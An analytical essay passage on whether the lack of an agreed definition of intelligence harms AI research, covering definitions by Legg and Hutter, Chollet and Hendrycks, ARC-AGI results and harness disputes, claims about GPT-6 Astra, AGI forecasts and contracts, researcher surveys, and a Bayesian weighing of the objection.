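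Some comparisons don't depend on the machine. If a third agent earned more than A in all three environments, it would score higher than A whatever the weights. But people already agree about such cases without a formula. They need help when each agent is better at something, as with a system that is good at algebra and one that is good at calming a child, and in those cases the ranking depends on the machine.

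Legg and Hutter were also unsure how well people would score on their measure. Much of the human brain deals with information from human senses, and they wondered whether some learning programs might match or beat people. That would not make the measure a bad definition of machine intelligence, but somebody trying to reproduce *human* intelligence could raise a machine's score without making it any more like a person.

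### Chollet's efficiency of learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure because developers can increase it by putting in more work or money. They can make a program play a card game well by writing a strategy into it or letting it practise on millions of games. Its results then reflect the work or money spent, and may be no evidence of whether it could learn another game.

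Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so somebody who plays well must have learned it and could probably learn other things too. Chollet thinks this is why people expected so much from chess programs. He concludes that the only skill that can demonstrate a machine's intelligence is the skill of learning new ones.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure takes account of what the system knew beforehand (its *priors*), how much practice it had (its *experience*), and how far the tasks differed from that practice (the *generalisation difficulty*). In outline, he averages this ratio over the tasks:

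generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

For example, suppose two programs reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 1, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If the first needs 90 units of practice, its efficiency is 1/100. If the second needs 10, its efficiency is 1/20, five times as high.

This definition is closer than Legg and Hutter's formula to what people mean by a quick learner, and it gives researchers a reason to prefer programs that learn from a few examples. But its quantities are hard to measure. A language model has read much of the internet, and nobody can say exactly how much of that text is relevant to a new puzzle. To get around this, Chollet wrote a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with puzzles that require little knowledge beyond what he thought people are born with.

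### Ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by comparison with people instead of by learning or reward. An AI qualifies if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists developed by analysing a century of test results. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

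Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 per cent. A system that scores 100 per cent in total meets their definition of AGI. They report scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
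| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The separate scores are more useful than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a person's corrections and applying them later. A researcher who accepts this definition therefore knows what to work on. Hendrycks and colleagues also test each ability separately, so they don't have to assume that abilities are correlated in machines as they are in people.

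The totals depend on the decision to weight all ten abilities equally. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74. If the three kinds of memory counted for 20 each instead, it would score 44. GPT-4 would score 41 and 24 under the same weightings. GPT-5 stays ahead either way because it did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, like the third agent in the example above. Whatever the weights, a system can reach 100 per cent only by getting full marks in everything. The weights matter most to the claim that GPT-5 is 57 per cent of the way to AGI, which would be doubtful under any weights because the remaining abilities may be the hardest to build.

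The choice of abilities changes what a machine must do to succeed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the theory lists 16 broad abilities. It adds that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its limbs and sensors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of the score to sensorimotor ability. A machine without a body could score 100 per cent on the first measure but no more than 50 per cent on the second.

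Testers must also decide, for example, which memory aids to allow when they adapt human tests to machines. Aguilera Briones adds that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether performing well when prompted is enough, which people need to know to apply the definition.

### Seventy years of narrower tests

The founders of artificial intelligence managed without an agreed definition of intelligence and described their goal in different ways. McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the field's name in their 1955 proposal for the founding workshop at Dartmouth College. Wang quotes Minsky as writing in 1985 that intelligence usually means "the ability to solve hard problems". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders, asked for behaviour that suits a system's purposes and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation.

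Chollet argues that, without a sharp definition of intelligence, researchers relied on unstated ones. Many early researchers thought of the mind as a collection of programs for particular tasks, so they tried to write human skills and knowledge into computers. Learning seemed so unimportant to them that AI textbooks often left it out until the mid-1980s. Yet as early as 1958, a researcher named Friedberg wrote that to make a machine that could practise a profession, people must either work out exactly what to tell it or build one that doesn't need exact instructions.

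Several big projects, including the General Problem Solver and later the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, aimed to replicate intelligence as a whole. Wang reports that none reached its declared goal. Most researchers then turned to practical problems and single abilities, and for a long time many in the field did not take seriously anyone who talked about "thinking machines". People who still wanted to build such machines needed a new name for their goal, and "artificial general intelligence" was one of the names they chose.

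Work on narrower tasks went much better. Researchers who wanted computers to recognise objects in photographs could test their programs on the same pictures and see whose made the fewest mistakes. Chollet considers such benchmarks a major driver of progress. He also suggests that AI has succeeded only at narrow tasks because researchers have defined the goal precisely and measured progress only for those tasks.

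If he is right, the critics have a point, because the field did well where it had clear goals and badly where it didn't. But narrow tasks are also easier, so we would expect researchers to succeed at them first anyway. Language models have since become much broader, although researchers still don't agree on what intelligence is. Their developers had an exact measure to improve, which was how well a model predicted the next word of a text. Few people would have defined intelligence that way, but models that got better at prediction also got better at translation, programming and arithmetic. Researchers can therefore move towards a goal by improving something else, provided the two turn out to be connected.

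Benchmarks can also mislead. Chollet points out that winning programs on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, are often too specialised to use on the real problem on which the competition was based.

### From ARC to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed ARC to accompany his definition of intelligence, so it is a good test of whether an explicit definition helps. Each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few examples of one pattern changing into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new pattern. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and that the best entry scored 24 per cent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's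 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Competition entries and commercial models work under different conditions, but the improvement is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experimenting how a game works and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without preparation, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

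The scoring rewards efficiency, in line with Chollet's definition. On each level, testers divide the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and square the result. If the person took 10 actions and the model took 20, the model gets 25 per cent. If the model took 100, it gets 1 per cent. A score of 30 per cent therefore doesn't mean the model solved 30 per cent of the games.

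But the testers count only actions in the game, not how long the model reasons between actions or how many similar games its developers trained it on. In Chollet's ratio, that training belongs in the denominator, because it adds to what the model knew beforehand. A company could therefore raise its model's score by training it on thousands of similar games, even if the model learned no more efficiently than before.

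### Scores from different harnesses

A model needs a *harness* to play these games, which is software that passes information between the model and the game and controls what the model remembers. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has a standard harness that lets a model keep notes from one action to the next. Another, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

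| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two lowest scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Astra's two scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two figures come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 and Sol's 7.8, still a very large improvement in a few months.

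The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the dispute over Sol's two scores, 7.8 and 38.3 per cent. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and OpenAI got the higher score by keeping it and condensing old material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripling, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

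OpenAI has a reasonable case for its settings. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly too, and nobody would say that this showed their true ability. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them and their cost. He rejected harnesses built for the benchmark, with good reason. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0 on one that they didn't, so the skill on the first game came largely from the makers.

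The choice of harness can matter more than how much reasoning a model does. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result with full reasoning in the standard one. Chollet's definition applies to a "system", but it doesn't specify whether Astra's memory software is part of that system or an external tool. As with Legg and Hutter's reference machine, the definition leaves the choice to testers, and the score depends heavily on it.

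### Better aim or better scores

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention.

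People who think tests guide research well enough will see this as the process working. Test designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, developers improve their machines until they can do them, and the designers look for new ones. ARC Prize also studied how the models played, and found signs that they relied on more than practice. A person who played the way they did would seem to understand the game. Opus 5 translated games into algebra, and Astra turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them.

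A sceptic will answer that the developers have raised the scores without making their systems more intelligent. When a school's exam results rise after the teachers have seen the style of the questions, we can't tell how much more the pupils know until they sit a different exam. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games, called Witness, that comes close to being a different exam. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out the rules of a familiar sort of game before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with Anthropic having trained it on similar games, but nobody outside the company knows what data it used.

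Astra's results were also uneven. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra made up fewer answers than its predecessor and did better at long office tasks. But it did worse at banking support and scientific programming, and its overall score on the firm's index at the time was the same. If Astra had become eight times as intelligent, as someone might conclude from the scores of 62.7 and 7.8, we would expect it to do clearly better on almost every task.

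I would not expect either side to be entirely right about every model, and these results suggest a mixture.

Practicing puzzle games probably helps a model learn new ones. This is a real ability, but a narrower one than people might infer from the scores.

Regnault's test for thermometers suggests a better approach. He trusted air thermometers because differently made ones agreed, and we can ask whether differently designed tests agree about which models have improved. Correlations between benchmarks show that they agree fairly well over several years of models. They agree much less about the newest models, and the versions of ARC-AGI don't share a scale, since Opus 5 scored 97.5, 90.4 and 30.2 per cent on them. For a stronger check, outsiders could choose a wide range of unfamiliar tasks before a model is ready and keep them secret until the developers have finished training it.

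The claim that researchers cannot aim at intelligence is therefore too strong. They can find something that people do and machines don't, such as storing new memories or working out an unfamiliar game, and they have good reason to prefer methods that enable machines to do it. They have much less basis for saying how far this brings them towards intelligence as a whole, and the working definitions differ on what else would be left to do.

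## Finding where the missing definition does damage

Researchers who can aim at intelligence may still be unable to tell when they have reached it. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Arseny Moskvichev says that AGI is so poorly defined that there is "no roadmap for reaching it, nor reliable way to identify it".

Much research can continue without a sharp definition of intelligence, but anyone who announces that AGI has arrived needs a way to tell which machines qualify. So does a forecaster who gives a date for its arrival, or a company whose contract depends on it. If the missing definition does damage, these announcements, forecasts and contracts are the best places to look.

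### An announcement in *Nature*

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published a commentary in *Nature* titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument and includes replies from philosophers.

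Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They admit that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But they think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. We judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They think we already have more evidence of general intelligence from today's language models than we usually ask of a person.

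Agreeing about people and calculators doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent if it resembles people in some ways and calculators in others, and Geach's argument about examples has the same limit.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table, listing a sensible reply to every message anyone could type, would fit the definition without being at all intelligent. Nobody could build the table, because a keyboard with 30 symbols allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ different messages of 60 characters, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin thinks this doesn't affect his objection. When he judges that another person is intelligent, he relies partly on knowing that the person has a human brain and isn't reading the answers off a phone. Similarly, a glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit in a shop is real, but not if you know that people have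 been making convincing imitations.

This is a good argument against *defining* intelligence by behaviour, but a weaker one against using behaviour as evidence of intelligence. It is weaker there because a language model is far too small to be such a table and must produce its answers some other way. Maudlin replies that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, and cites language models as proof. But that assumes they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

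Chen and colleagues also discussed several other objections.

| Objection | What both sides accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Models don't act on their own | They rarely start anything until a user asks | Whether intelligence requires setting your own goals |
| Models have no bodies | They have none | Whether controlling a body is part of general intelligence |
| Models learn inefficiently | Children need far less data | Whether efficient learning is part of intelligence |
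| Models make things up | They sometimes state falsehoods confidently | Whether these errors are like people's false memories |

The disputes about goals, bodies and learning are mostly about what the word "intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues say the Oracle of Delphi could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. They also say a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. Anyone who accepts Chollet's definition will call the faster learner more intelligent, and no new fact about language models would show which side is right.

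Some of the confusion comes from the commentary itself. Daniel Story pointed out that it defines AGI by what people can do, but then says that requiring a body is biased towards people. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the commentary for slipping from general intelligence to AGI. Stating a definition and using it consistently would have prevented both problems.

The dispute about errors is more factual. One reader suggested that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her answers were likely to be wrong, but that a model's mistakes are unpredictable. Researchers could check this by asking both to rate their confidence in each answer. But few of the replies questioned what the models had achieved, and Maudlin said that no output, however good, would persuade him by itself, so more test results would do little to end the disagreement.

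### Claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about that time. He added that "it might be about this model". OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

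Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition and no further evidence. The missing definition does obvious damage here, because nobody can check his claim. Huang also had a commercial interest in making it. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that his post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia units used to train the model. That interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask what he meant by AGI.

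A claim that comes with a definition is easier to assess. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Business Standard compares Astra's results with that definition. On a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step work. It is clearly better than its predecessor, but these scores don't show that it outperforms people at most paid work, much of which doesn't involve a computer.

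*Do we already have AGI?* considers a test that an AI passes if you would rather hire it than a person for almost any job. Todd, writing when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model, thought it clear that no AI passed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus estimated that Astra met one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model seems to be a genuine advance. He says the key question is how robust its abilities are, and expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Researchers can test this prediction by giving it such tasks. He also complains that the public knows little about how Astra works, and OpenAI could tell people more.

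The dispute over Astra is therefore more factual than the one over the *Nature* commentary. But evidence about Astra's robustness wouldn't fully settle the dispute. Someone who thinks AGI means learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do could accept all of Marcus's evidence and still agree with Brockman, because Astra did that according to one of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### Solving quantum gravity as a test

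In September 2025 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model would count as AGI if it worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes Deutsch's reply: "I think it would, yes."

The demand for an explanation is sensible, because it should exclude a model that found the right equations by luck. But AGI can't require solving quantum gravity, since no person has done it. Passing the test would be evidence of general intelligence, but we couldn't conclude anything from a failure.

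It might even be hard to tell whether a model had passed Altman's test, because the test depends on another goal without a sharp definition. Physicists who disagree about UV-completeness, for instance, could disagree about the result. Chess too once looked like a test that only a generally intelligent machine could pass, which is another reason for caution.

Still, a machine that did this would be extraordinary whatever people called it. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* asks why it wouldn't be obvious when somebody had built AGI, if AGI is so momentous. One answer is that some achievements would be obvious, but people have been arguing about machines that fall short of them.

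### Forecasts that depend on the wording

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times about when machines will outperform people. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group asked them to estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury, and to consider when this will be feasible rather than when it will be adopted.

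In the 2023 round, researchers gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. But as Aguilera Briones notes, the forecast date for a 50 per cent chance of full automation of labour was 2116.

This gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because the question about jobs also concerned what machines could do. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, calls the two questions "conceptually similar" and says the one about full automation also got "strikingly later" answers in 2016.

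The lack of a definition of intelligence doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both questions describe their events fairly exactly and without mentioning intelligence. Perhaps people think of a short piece of computer work when they read "task" and a nurse's whole week when they read "occupation", which a sharp definition of intelligence wouldn't prevent. Or the researchers may have had no settled opinion about when machines would match people, in which case neither date deserves much trust.

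The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 that asked about a different event, a "rapid AI progress" scenario. The panel included economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters as well as AI scientists. Because the people and the event were both different, comparing its forecast dates with those from AI Impacts can't show whether experts have changed their minds.

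Forecasters also have to choose an event that matters. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues that machines will surpass people at every task only after the changes that deserve attention. People who want to reduce the risks from AI might care more about the point when they can no longer do much about them. But the same page says that this event is vaguely defined and that they may lose this ability gradually. A forecaster may therefore have to choose between a clear event that comes too late to be useful and an earlier one that nobody can date exactly.

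### What OpenAI and Microsoft agreed

Contracts need a clear threshold for AGI more than forecasts do, because crossing it can change who owns what. OpenAI and Microsoft have tried several. Under the terms in force from 2019, as Aguilera Briones reconstructs them from public reports, OpenAI would initially decide whether it had reached AGI. In December 2024, journalists reported the agreement that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

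*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this profit test a stark departure from the definition in OpenAI's charter. An accountant could apply the test, which is an advantage in a contract. But a company with an unintelligent product might pass if it had no competitors, and one that gave away a highly intelligent machine would fail.

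In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would continue until AGI. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and no longer tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. Aguilera Briones points out that the companies didn't explain the change in the public documents or say whether the panel still has a role.

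This history fits the critics' claim that nobody could tell when AGI had arrived, though the companies may have had other reasons for rewriting the contract. It also shows that the people bound by a bad test can sometimes replace it. A government that copies a company's definition into its laws may find the definition harder to replace. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that import both their AI systems and the standards for judging them, because these countries usually have no say when the standards change.

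### Asking researchers what they mean

If the word "intelligence" had no shared meaning, we would expect researchers to disagree widely about what it involves. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They took ten recurring criteria from a list of 72 definitions and other literature, gave each a short working definition, and asked researchers which ones were relevant to their own use of the word. They recruited through social media and mailing lists in fields including computer science, psychology and philosophy, and got 303 complete responses.

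About 86 per cent chose generalisation, and about 83 per cent chose adaptability and reasoning. Only 23 per cent chose having a body. Answers hardly differed by field, type of employer or career stage. This suggests more agreement than psychologists showed in 1921 or 1986, but ticking items on a list is easier than writing a definition. Two popular items also overlapped, since "generalisation" meant handling new kinds of data and situations, and "adaptability" included handling novel tasks.

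Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many stopped right after the questions about themselves. Højer and colleagues suggest that even interested researchers may find it hard to say what they mean by intelligence. That may be true, though people abandon surveys for many reasons.

The respondents agreed much less about machines. Only 29 per cent thought the language models of the time were intelligent. Between 54 and 59 per cent said the models lacked generalisation, adaptability or reasoning, so people disagreed about whether the models met standards that most respondents accepted. Some of this disagreement must have been about facts. Models have also improved a great deal since, so the same people might answer differently now.

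Only 16.2 per cent of the survey's respondents named developing intelligent systems as a research goal. The critics' argument doesn't apply to the others, because an undefined goal can't misdirect people who aren't pursuing it. But 240 respondents worked or studied in universities and only 59 in industry, so the survey is a poor guide to the companies that do pursue AGI. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to think that such systems already existed. Optimists may be more likely to choose that goal, or having it may make people quicker to see intelligence in existing systems.

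### The case that the goal harms research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the strongest case that the missing definition harms research itself. They argue that focusing on AGI "undermines our ability to choose effective goals" and describe six traps that this focus makes worse.

Three of these traps depend heavily on a vague goal. People who all use the word "AGI" may assume they share an aim, and so never discuss what it should be. They may put off deciding what a system is for by calling it "general", a word with at least eight meanings in the field, from handling many tasks to doing something that surprises people. Vague claims are also hard to refute. For example, one team said that a model showed "imagination" when it linked objects to their wider visual context. If nobody says beforehand what imagination would require, almost any interesting result could support the claim. Researchers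 can also try many things, find one that works, and present it as though they had predicted it.

The other traps would remain even with a perfect definition. Companies can choose a goal because it is profitable, leave out people their products will affect, or treat a choice of values as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the $100 billion test even though it is exact. They also criticise researchers for chasing top scores on benchmarks, which exact measures make easier, and are sceptical even of ARC for this reason.

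Their evidence is mainly examples and earlier studies of machine learning. They don't compare groups that pursue AGI with groups that don't, so we can't tell how much pursuing AGI worsens problems the field already had. But a vague goal very plausibly makes it easier to overstate a result.

They also consider the reply that people should improve the definition and keep the goal. They admit they can't rule this out, but prefer many specific goals, partly because the word "AGI" attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is surely at least as vague as intelligence. Their objection therefore depends on what this particular vague word leads people to do, not on vagueness alone.

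Aguilera Briones makes a narrower case about the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that whether these systems count as AGI depends on what a definition measures.

| What the definition measures | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | AGI, if people accept the choice of tasks |
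| Economic value | Undecided without evidence about replacing workers |
| Depth and breadth of ability | "Emerging" AGI, a first stage |
| The full range of human mental abilities | Not AGI |
| Efficiency of learning | Not AGI |

Some of these verdicts may be out of date, particularly the last, which relied on the winning score of 24 per cent in the 2025 ARC competition. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions himself, and he says nobody has tested whether other people would score them the same way. Even without his scores, the problem with the claim is easy to see, because outperforming "a well-educated adult" on *many* tasks leaves the speaker free to pick the tasks.

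He concludes that nobody can publicly certify AGI without a fixed definition and a procedure for applying it. But he limits this conclusion to decisions that depend on the label. He says research on how to supervise AI systems, or whether they deceive people, can continue without such a definition.

### Stating a test for each purpose

If the trouble comes from using one label for many decisions, people could state a separate test for each. Toner, who writes about AI policy, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AGI was so far off that people could refer to it without caring exactly what counted. Now that AI systems are much closer, the differences between those ideas matter. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, an online discussion of her essay, adds that more specific terms make theories easier to disprove.

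OpenAI already does something like this for computer security. According to Business Standard, its internal rules have a "Critical" threshold for models that can, largely by themselves, find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks. OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed this threshold and restricted its most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. It didn't first have to decide whether Astra was AGI. In Science News, the computer scientist Ben Recht makes a similar point about everyday uses. He doesn't think it matters whether models are generally intelligent, and the article suggests that the cost of each task may matter far more.

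This reply addresses most of the damage to contracts and forecasts, and much of the damage to announcements. If Huang had named a test, people could have checked whether Astra passed it. Specifying a test in advance also helps with the vague research claims that worry Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, because researchers can't choose a convenient one afterwards.

It doesn't guarantee that the test is a good one. David Rein, who evaluates AI models, told Science News that benchmarks can reasonably compare models but reveal little about how the models will perform in the real world. It also leaves open who sets the test. OpenAI wrote its own security threshold and decided that Astra had crossed it. That decision is easier to trust because it restricted the company's own product, but a company might also have reasons to set a threshold that its products never reach.

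Unclear claims about research can also harm the research itself, because funders act on them. A laboratory that promises AGI may attract money and computing power that would otherwise have gone to work with a modest, testable goal. This is one reason Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want computing power spread more evenly among different goals. Nobody has measured how much useful work has lost resources this way. A first step would be to compare the funding of similar projects whose leaders did and did not promise AGI.

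## Weighing the objection as evidence

A critic can admit that some sciences succeeded without a definition and still call the lack of one a bad sign. This is more reasonable than saying that the lack proves researchers are deluded, but it leaves open how much the lack should lower our confidence. That depends on how much more common we expect it to be in research that is failing than in research that is going well.

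### Turning the objection into a number

The calculation is easiest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent gives odds of 1 and 75 per cent gives odds of 3. When we get new evidence, we multiply the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a medical test, where the ratio for a positive result is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. If those shares are 90 and 10 per cent, a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by nine.

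We can treat the missing definition as a test result for a research programme, meaning a line of research held together over years by shared aims, assumptions and methods. We made up the figures below to show the method, because nobody has counted real programmes. For now, we'll call a programme "sound" if it will eventually reach its goal, and we'll assume even starting odds that it will.

Suppose 80 per cent of sound young programmes lack a definition of their subject, and so do 95 per cent of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.84. To turn odds back into a probability, we divide them by themselves plus one:

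0.84 / 1.84 ≈ 46 per cent

The objection has cost the programme only four percentage points, because almost every young programme has the same fault.

The lack of a definition should count for more against an old programme, because its researchers have had time to work out what they are studying. Suppose that after several decades 40 per cent of sound programmes and 90 per cent of unsound ones still lack a definition. The likelihood ratio is then 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44, and confidence that the programme is sound falls from 50 to 31 per cent. AI research is seventy years old, so the case of an old programme is the fairer comparison.

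But we usually know more about an old programme than whether it has a definition. Suppose this one has also done steadily better on new tests, and that such success is four times as likely in sound programmes as in unsound ones. Multiplying the odds of 0.44 by 4 gives about 1.78, which raises our confidence that the programme is sound to 64 per cent.

### Changing the inputs

These results depend heavily on where we start.

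| Confidence at the start | After decades without a definition | After steady success as well |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 31% | 64% |
| 80% | 64% | 88% |

Two people can therefore agree about how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the programme. A large likelihood ratio doesn't guarantee a high probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American picked at random from those alive at the start of 2000. People who died that year were about ten times as likely as survivors to be 75 or over, so being that old is strong evidence that he died. Yet the probability that he died is still only about 8 per cent, because it started below 1 per cent. Overlooking the starting probability is called the *base-rate fallacy*.

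How much success on tests should count is just as debatable. If developers had trained their systems on similar tests, success might be only 1.5 times as likely in a sound programme as in an unsound one, and confidence would end at 40 per cent instead of 64. Success would have to be 2.25 times as likely to cancel out the missing definition.

Suppose a critic wants to lower the probability that a research programme is sound from 50 to 5 per cent, using only its lack of a definition. That lack would have to be 19 times as common in unsound programmes as in sound ones. Even if every unsound programme lacked a definition, at most about one in nineteen old, sound programmes could lack one. That is hard to believe, since biology is old and sound and still has no agreed definition of life. Biology is only one case, but the critic would need some reason to think it so unusual.

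This method does not require exact figures. Rough upper and lower bounds are often enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and knows only that the ratio lies between 0.3 and 0.8 will end up between 23 and 44 per cent. In that range, the objection counts against the programme but is far from decisive.

### Fixing what "sound" means

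Calling a research programme sound could mean that it will reach its goal, that its experiments will teach people something lasting, or that the thing it is looking for exists. Research on phlogiston was sound only in the second sense. Each sense needs its own probability estimate, so we have to choose one before estimating anything.

It is easy to switch from one claim to another partway through the argument. A defender might raise the odds that AI research is useful by citing the translation programs it has produced, which are good evidence for that claim, and then report the result as a 64 per cent chance of AGI. A critic might show that no single ability underlies intelligence and conclude that nobody will ever build a machine that can do office work.

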